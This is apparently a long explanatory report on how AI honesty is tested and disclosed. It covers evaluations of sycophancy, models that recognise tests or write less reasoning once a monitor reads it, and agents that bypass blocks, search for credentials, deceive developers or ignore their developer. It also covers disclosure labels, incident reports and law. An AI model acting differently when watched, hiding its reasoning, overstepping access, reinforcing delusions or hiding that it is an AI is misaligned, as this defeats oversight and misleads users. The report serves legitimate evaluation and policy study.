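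Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and two of its own models. A version of Claude played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Claude Opus 4 then scored the tested models' behaviour, and people reviewed some of the conversations. Anthropic concluded that every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy.

In the long conversations, when a simulated user expressed apparently delusional beliefs, a model generally disagreed at first and suggested that the user seek help, which is all a single question would have shown. If the user ignored this, the model would start to encourage the beliefs after a few turns. This was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Even o3, when told to emphasise empathy, went along with a simulated cancer patient's increasingly elaborate story that her doctor was poisoning her.

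A competitor has less reason than the developer to overlook a model's faults. It isn't neutral either, but in its report Anthropic rated o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved as its own models. The report's general findings are more useful than its numbers, because the average scores depended on 250 fairly arbitrary starting prompts, and the researchers warn that the absolute values mean nothing. They also had more experience with Claude and couldn't read the OpenAI models' private reasoning.

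The companies tested models through their APIs and relaxed some of the safety filters, so the results may not match what people saw in ChatGPT or Claude. Both companies have since replaced these models. Anthropic released some of its test materials so others could repeat the work, which may prove more valuable than the rankings.

### Models that recognise a test

A low rate of dishonesty is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, three days to examine a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 (36%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that bad data would do.

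Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, though they look like a huge improvement, were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of possible testing and Apollo had so little time to test it. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

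Tests with planted faults may be particularly easy for a model to recognise, because impossible tasks look suspicious. OpenAI found that in a test of very hard hacking problems, Astra often reasoned about whether someone had made the task impossible on purpose.

A model may notice a test without changing what it does. OpenAI therefore also looks for runs in which reasoning about oversight seems to have led to the good behaviour, which it calls oversight gaming. Another model judges this by reading the reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't establish the cause. The method also misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol, and in one test it wrote disproportionately little after learning that a monitor would read the text. A low count of suspicious remarks may become less reassuring as models improve.

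Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI tested Astra in simulated security exercises, where it sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often considered that the whole setting might be simulated, which it was. If it deceived people only when it correctly judged that nobody real was involved, the test exaggerates the danger. But AISI notes that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before doing something forbidden. AISI is running further experiments to see how much Astra's suspicion affected its actions.

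OpenAI also writes some tests only after training has finished, so that the model can't have learned them. In one of these, a program or website blocks the model partway through a task. Astra tried to get round the block in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. This test measures obedience rather than honesty, but developers could also write honesty tests after training.

### Model graders and artificial tasks

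People can't read tens of thousands of conversations, so most of these tests use a language model to grade them. These graders make mistakes, and some favour clever bluffs. Kalai and colleagues note that model graders may occasionally accept an incorrect bluff as correct.

Researchers have several ways to limit errors and bias in grading by AI models. In MASK, the grader only extracts the value given in each answer, and a program compares the values. Ren and colleagues found this more reliable than asking a model whether two answers conflicted. When Claude scored conversations for Anthropic, the names of the models were hidden, so it could favour its own family only if it recognised their style or a model identified itself. Researchers can also check a sample by hand to estimate how often the grader errs, though 150 examples from many models are too few to show much about its accuracy on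 any one of them.

OpenAI now replays real work to make the tests more like ordinary use. It took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each regenerate it. A language model simulated the tools so that no action could do real damage. Another model flagged misbehaviour and rated its severity.

Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Less serious flags, which include overstated confidence and false claims of success, occurred in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. Flags related to deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that became less frequent, while flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent.

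The replay was realistic but not perfect. A model that tried to pick the original from each pair chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the awareness expressed in their reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

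The grader relied on the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, so some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see. This matters more for a misleading report than for a deleted file, which shows up in the agent's actions. Another limitation is that the tasks came from OpenAI's staff, who probably write more precise instructions than a shopkeeper would.

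Precise instructions can make a large difference. In AISI's simulated security exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet. When they ruled this out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The tenant's request to import her sales didn't mention her accountant's password because it hadn't occurred to her that the agent might use it.

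## What developers disclose and whether it helps users

A tester can run the same sales import 500 times and count how often an agent uses a password it shouldn't, while the tenant will run it once. The count protects her only if she hears about it before she hands over her files and can tell what to do about it. Developers disclose information about their systems in at least six ways, most of which suit people other than her.

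| Disclosure | Who can use it, and when | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice beside the answer | Any user, while reading | That answers can be wrong, but usually not which ones |
| Label for AI identity or advertising | Any user, while reading | Whether a machine is answering, and who paid |
| Release notes | Users who look for them, after a change | That past experience may no longer apply |
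| System card | Researchers, journalists and business customers, at release | Error rates and known faults in tests |
| Incident report | Researchers, regulators and other developers, often months later | That a kind of dishonest behaviour is possible |
| Outside audit | Researchers and regulators, after the audit | Whether the developer's claims hold up when someone else looks |

Researchers have decent evidence on how notices and labels affect users' judgment, because they can show them to some people and withhold them from others. They have much less evidence on the documents further down the table, which few users read.

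### Warnings that never change

Chat products commonly show a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" near the box where users type. The line is true, and it may remind a newcomer that the assistant is fallible. But it appears with right and wrong answers alike, so at best it lowers the user's trust in all of them by the same amount.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three measures, including a disclaimer, meant to improve how people rely on a language model's advice. Its 400 participants answered logic questions and estimation tasks, saw the model's advice with one of the measures, and answered again. The measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't help people rely on the advice when they should. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, all participants also read that the adviser might be wrong, but without feedback they still relied on an always-wrong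 adviser as much as on an always-right one.

A model can also put a warning in the answer itself, such as a statement that it isn't a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sonali Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images to models from 2022 to 2025 and counted how many answers included a medical disclaimer. The share fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

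It's unclear whether patients lost much. The study counted disclaimers but didn't test their effect on readers, and a disclaimer on every answer would be as uninformative as the line under the chat box. But a disclaimer on a quarter of answers could be useful if those are the riskier ones. When only 1% of answers have a disclaimer, hardly any risky answers can have one, and the rest sound more certain than they would with it. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, more certain wording raised people's confidence in an answer whether or not it was right.

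### A failure rate compared with a warning

Suppose a developer tested its assistant and reported that 12 of 100 commercial lease summaries left out a clause that could cost the tenant money, and that 2 of 100 spreadsheet formulas were wrong. The warning "can make mistakes" applies to both tasks, but the error rates give users reason to treat the two tasks differently.

A lawyer would charge the tenant $300 to read the lease and would find any missing clause. A missing clause costs $4,000 on average. Paying the lawyer makes sense if

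*p* × $4,000 > $300,

where *p* is the chance that the summary omits such a clause. The break-even point is 7.5%. At 12%, she can expect to lose $480 by skipping the lawyer, so she should pay. If the rate were 2%, the expected loss would be $80 and she could reasonably take the risk. The general warning leaves her to guess *p*, and a tidy summary will probably make her guess low.

A result of 12 in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 20%, so even here the case for the lawyer isn't certain. The rate applies only to the model tested and to leases like those in the test. It would improve her calibration but not her discrimination, because it can't show which summaries are bad. Identifying those would take a warning that appears when the model's confidence is low.

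Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected how much they trusted it, and that the effect of the stated figure could change with what they observed. The study used simple prediction models, not chatbots. My guess is that the stated figure matters more where people see few of the errors, as with leases, but the study did not test this.

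Some rates are already public. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes a web page where OpenAI publishes its own test scores for each model under four headings: harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), hallucinations, and how the model ranks instructions from different sources. The hallucination scores come closest to what the tenant needs, but they measure factual errors. None of the four headings covers whether a model gives a false account of its own work.

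### System cards and release notes

System cards contain much of the published evidence on honesty, such as how often a model invents a result when a tool is missing. To use this evidence, the tenant would have to know which model her product runs, find the test most like her task, and work out what the score means for her. Some results, such as OpenAI's ratios between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, aren't rates, so she couldn't put them into the formula above.

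A card can also reassure her about the wrong thing. If she wants files reviewed, for example, Claude Fable 5's low rate of dishonest coding summaries doesn't show that it will report honestly on its review. A card would be more useful to her if it gave an absolute rate, the number of runs and an example of the task. A business that buys access for a thousand employees can pay someone to interpret the card, and a journalist or comparison site can do it for everyone else. System cards probably help ordinary users mainly through these journalists and sites.

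Users should be able to tell from release notes when to stop relying on their experience of a product. In its review of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI conceded that it hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that the release notes contained too little about it. Release notes also cover only the changes a company knows it has made, so they could not have included the accidental faults that made Claude worse in August 2025.

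The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, gives AI developers one point for each of 100 items of information they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, though part of the fall may be due to the researchers changing some of the items and adding companies. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

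To score on one of the items, a developer must disclose the five largest sources of usage data that went into building the model. Usage data is data from the developer's own products, such as the tenant's thumbs-up. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero on this item because the company disclosed nothing about these sources. So the tenant can't look up how much of the model's training came from people like her.

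The index scores companies only on what they disclose, so a company that published a very low honesty score would do better than one that kept a high score secret. This suits an index of transparency, but it makes the total score a poor guide to which assistant to trust.

### Whether the user is talking to an AI

So far the tenant has known that she is using an AI system, but she may not know it when she opens the chat window on her insurer's website. If she thinks she is talking to a person, she might share more about her finances or expect that person to remember a promise.

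AISI's *RealityTest* studied what happens when people try to find out whether they are talking to a person or an AI. To learn where people are unsure, AISI surveyed 500 people in the UK and read 50 Reddit threads. Of the survey participants who had been unsure, 90% described commercial settings such as customer service. Scams and fake dating profiles were rarer in the survey but came up often on Reddit. A third kind of case involved AI companions, where users know at the start that they are talking to a machine but may later forget it.

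The institute then asked 784 people from 49 countries, in five languages, what they would write or say in such situations. Only 31% would ask a direct question such as "Are you an AI?" Others would ask whether the other party was married, propose a video call, or ask for a cupcake recipe to see if they got one. Some would drop the conversation. People were much less likely to ask directly on a dating site, presumably because the question would insult a real person.

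AISI sent the resulting 3,152 messages to 17 text models and 6 speech models. When asked directly, text models disclosed that they were AI 8% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, and speech models did so 10% to 57% of the time. GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of interactions overall and GPT-5.1 in 86%, while Google's models were among those that disclosed least often. The phrasing of the question accounted for 26% to 37% of the variation in responses, and the choice of model for only 10% to 18%.

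If models disclosed their identity only when asked directly, and 31% of unsure users asked a direct question, the best text model would disclose its identity to about 29% of unsure users (0.31 × 0.92) and the worst to about 2%. The real figures should be higher because indirect questions sometimes get a disclosure too, but they can't rise much for a model that doesn't disclose its identity even when asked directly.

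The overall rates are a rough measure of honesty. A model that simply provides a cupcake recipe when asked for one hasn't disclosed that it is an AI, but it hasn't lied. AISI sorted responses into disclosures, evasions and claims to be human, and only the last are plainly dishonest. The participants were also responding to an imagined situation, and people might ask more or less directly in a real one.

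The most important result is that companies building products on these models can largely stop them from disclosing that they are AI. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" to a model's instructions reduced disclosure to between 3% and 27% across all the models. Claude Opus's rate fell from close to 90% to below 5%. An insurer that wanted its chat assistant to pass for a person would need to add only one line, which its customers wouldn't see. A permanent label on the screen is therefore a better safeguard than the model's answer, provided that someone requires the insurer to display it.

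Knowing that an adviser is an AI doesn't necessarily protect people from it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labelling a sycophantic reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but not its influence on them. In Erlei's market game, the expert's identity did affect people's choices. When customers had no protection against fraud, 66% went to the expert if it was human, but only 44% to 50% did if it was a language model. Their caution was justified, because the model had been instructed to maximise the expert's earnings and undertreated them. When the expert was liable for curing the problem, about 78% took part whether the expert was a human or a model.

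### Showing customers what the AI is for

Erlei also tested a fuller disclosure, in which customers learned the AI's objective. The experiment used the same game, in which an expert can sell a cheap treatment that cures only minor problems. Human experts could now let Claude 3.5 Sonnet set their prices and choose treatments, and most did. In one version, Claude was always instructed to maximise the expert's earnings. In the other, experts could choose its objective from a list that included maximising the expert's earnings, maximising the total earnings of expert and customer, and treating both fairly.

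The 610 customers always saw each expert's prices and whether that expert had delegated to the AI. Half also saw the AI's objective. The table shows the results where customers could neither verify the treatment nor hold the expert liable.

| Who set the AI's objective | Customers saw it | Customers who went to an expert | Average customer earnings | Average expert earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
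| The expert | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| The expert | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| The researcher (expert's earnings only) | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| The researcher (expert's earnings only) | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

A customer who stayed away from every expert earned 1.6. When the AI was selfish and its objective was hidden, customers on average would have earned more by staying away, yet more of them went to an expert than when they could see the objective. The selfish AI set lower prices than the others, and customers who didn't know its objective took the low price as a good offer.

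Disclosure helped most when customers had a better AI to switch to. Where experts had chosen the AIs' objectives, the share of customers who picked a selfish AI fell from 53% to 11% when customers could see the objectives, and the share who picked one that maximised total earnings rose from 20% to 58%. The market then produced 74% of its potential income, compared with 51% or 52% in the other three conditions.

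Companies may not volunteer this information, because experts earned the most, 1.9, from a selfish AI with a hidden objective (last column). If everyone has to disclose, however, experts earn more when they can choose the AI's objective (1.5) than when the AI is selfish (1.1), because considerate objectives attract customers. This supports requiring everyone to disclose. Liability improved the market's efficiency by about 35 percentage points, compared with about 20 for disclosure. Once experts were liable, disclosing the objective made no significant difference.

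Disclosure would probably help less in a real product. The customers knew that the stated objective was true because the researcher ran the game, but users have no such guarantee when a company says its assistant puts them first. An instruction in a prompt is also only part of what shapes a commercial model, which may have learned to please people from millions of ratings, and a one-line objective would leave that out. The customers also understood what a selfish expert could do to them, because they had passed a comprehension test that, together with other checks, turned away around 60% of applicants.

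The sponsorship labels in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues barely changed what people bought. This result may differ from Erlei's because Erlei's customers saw the objective beside four competing offers before choosing, when they had very few other facts, while the book buyers saw the label in the middle of a persuasive conversation. If so, a line about commissions on the page where the tenant picks an insurance assistant would help her more than a tag beside each recommendation.

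### OpenAI's incident reports

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment in its models, along with its first six cases, including the agent that invented earnings figures. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, the company defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. That definition would cover lying to a user about finished work.

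OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", according to ITPro. It had often waited to combine several cases in one report or added them to a new model's system card. It now intends to publish cases even when "we haven't fully explained or mitigated the behavior", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to make it public. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks.

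| Track | Kind of case | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, generally involving third parties | No fixed deadline |

A published report covers what happened, any harm, how the company discovered it and what the company will do next. OpenAI may put out a first notice before an investigation ends, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

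The attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). So OpenAI would have no deadline for disclosing the cases the public most wants to hear about. This is partly defensible, since a company needs time to fix a security flaw before the public learns of it. But the same rule gives OpenAI the most freedom over when to disclose the incidents that could hurt it most.

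The main objection is that OpenAI decides what qualifies for disclosure. Employees who argue for making a case public and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but the decision stays inside the company. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* describes one such decision. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Someone outside the company might have disagreed on both points but had no chance to. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software, only after others had reported it.

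The new procedure partly answers this, because it covers behaviour that falls short of a security breach and, according to Fried and Sabin, favours disclosure when a case's importance is unclear. In NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called it a step in the right direction but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI wants to write more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express. Until more objective criteria exist, outsiders can't tell whether a month with few or no disclosures reflects good behaviour or strict selection of cases.

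The oldest case in OpenAI's first batch dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. Deadlines would have shortened that delay only if somebody had recognised the case and flagged it. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened.

The reports are of limited use to the tenant. As Constantin (2026) points out in *Not solved*, all six involve unreleased models or training runs, so they don't establish that the ChatGPT on her screen behaves the same way. For instance, an unreleased version of Astra wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer, but OpenAI says the released version hasn't. The company also says the six cases aren't a full account of what it knows.

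Counting the reports would mislead a user. If one developer published twenty cases and another published none, she might choose the second, which may not be looking for them. She can learn more from what the reports describe. For example, the case of the agent that cited its own upload gives her a reason to check who published a source. But a list of possible failures doesn't show how common each one is, so she can't judge from it whether this one justifies five minutes of checking.

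### Outside audits

An outside audit addresses the objection that the company picks its own evidence. According to The Geek's Russian news report *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, Apollo Research has agreed a four-month pilot with OpenAI. Six specialists will look for signs that models secretly sabotage their instructions or hide such behaviour during tests. They will have access to some of the code and training data, test results and intermediate versions of models. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, so four months inside the company would be a large improvement.

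OpenAI can still refuse access to particular information for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential data and some of the evidence, but can't have a conclusion removed for being unfavourable. It is right to protect the conclusions over the evidence, although readers may have to accept a conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it. OpenAI also has agreements with three other research groups, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

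The tenant could benefit from these reports even though she will probably never read either one and sabotage is very different from a missing roof clause. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, every figure in its system card is too favourable, and any failure rate she gets from a journalist or a comparison site is too low. People with access inside the company are better able to discover this than people who can only send the model questions.

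### What the law requires

No law required OpenAI to adopt its reporting procedure or its audits, so it can change or abandon either. Legal disclosure duties mostly concern whether the user is dealing with an AI system, and only some cover dishonesty.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The rule rightly makes providers responsible for disclosure, because users who are told at the start don't have to ask. The same article requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and labels on deepfakes. The text adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date.

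American states have taken narrower approaches. California's B.O.T. Act, in effect since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote, but it doesn't require every bot to identify itself. A later California law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when a customer clearly asks. AISI found that only 31% of people ask directly, so a rule like Utah's will probably miss most of the people it is meant to protect.

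California also has a law on the most capable models, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report when they release such a model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An assistant that tells a shopkeeper it has read 36 spreadsheets when it read 20 falls far below that threshold.

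General consumer law covers some of the remaining cases because it forbids companies to make false claims about what they sell. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. An order made final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and tell past subscribers about the service's limits. But the case was about advertising claims, so a company that promised nothing about its lease summaries would face little risk of similar action.

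Texas applied the same kind of law to a failure rate. Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records, had advertised a rate of severe hallucinations below one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company, which denied wrongdoing, agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it uses in its marketing. A hospital can then apply the same definition to a few hundred of its own records and see whether it gets a similar number.
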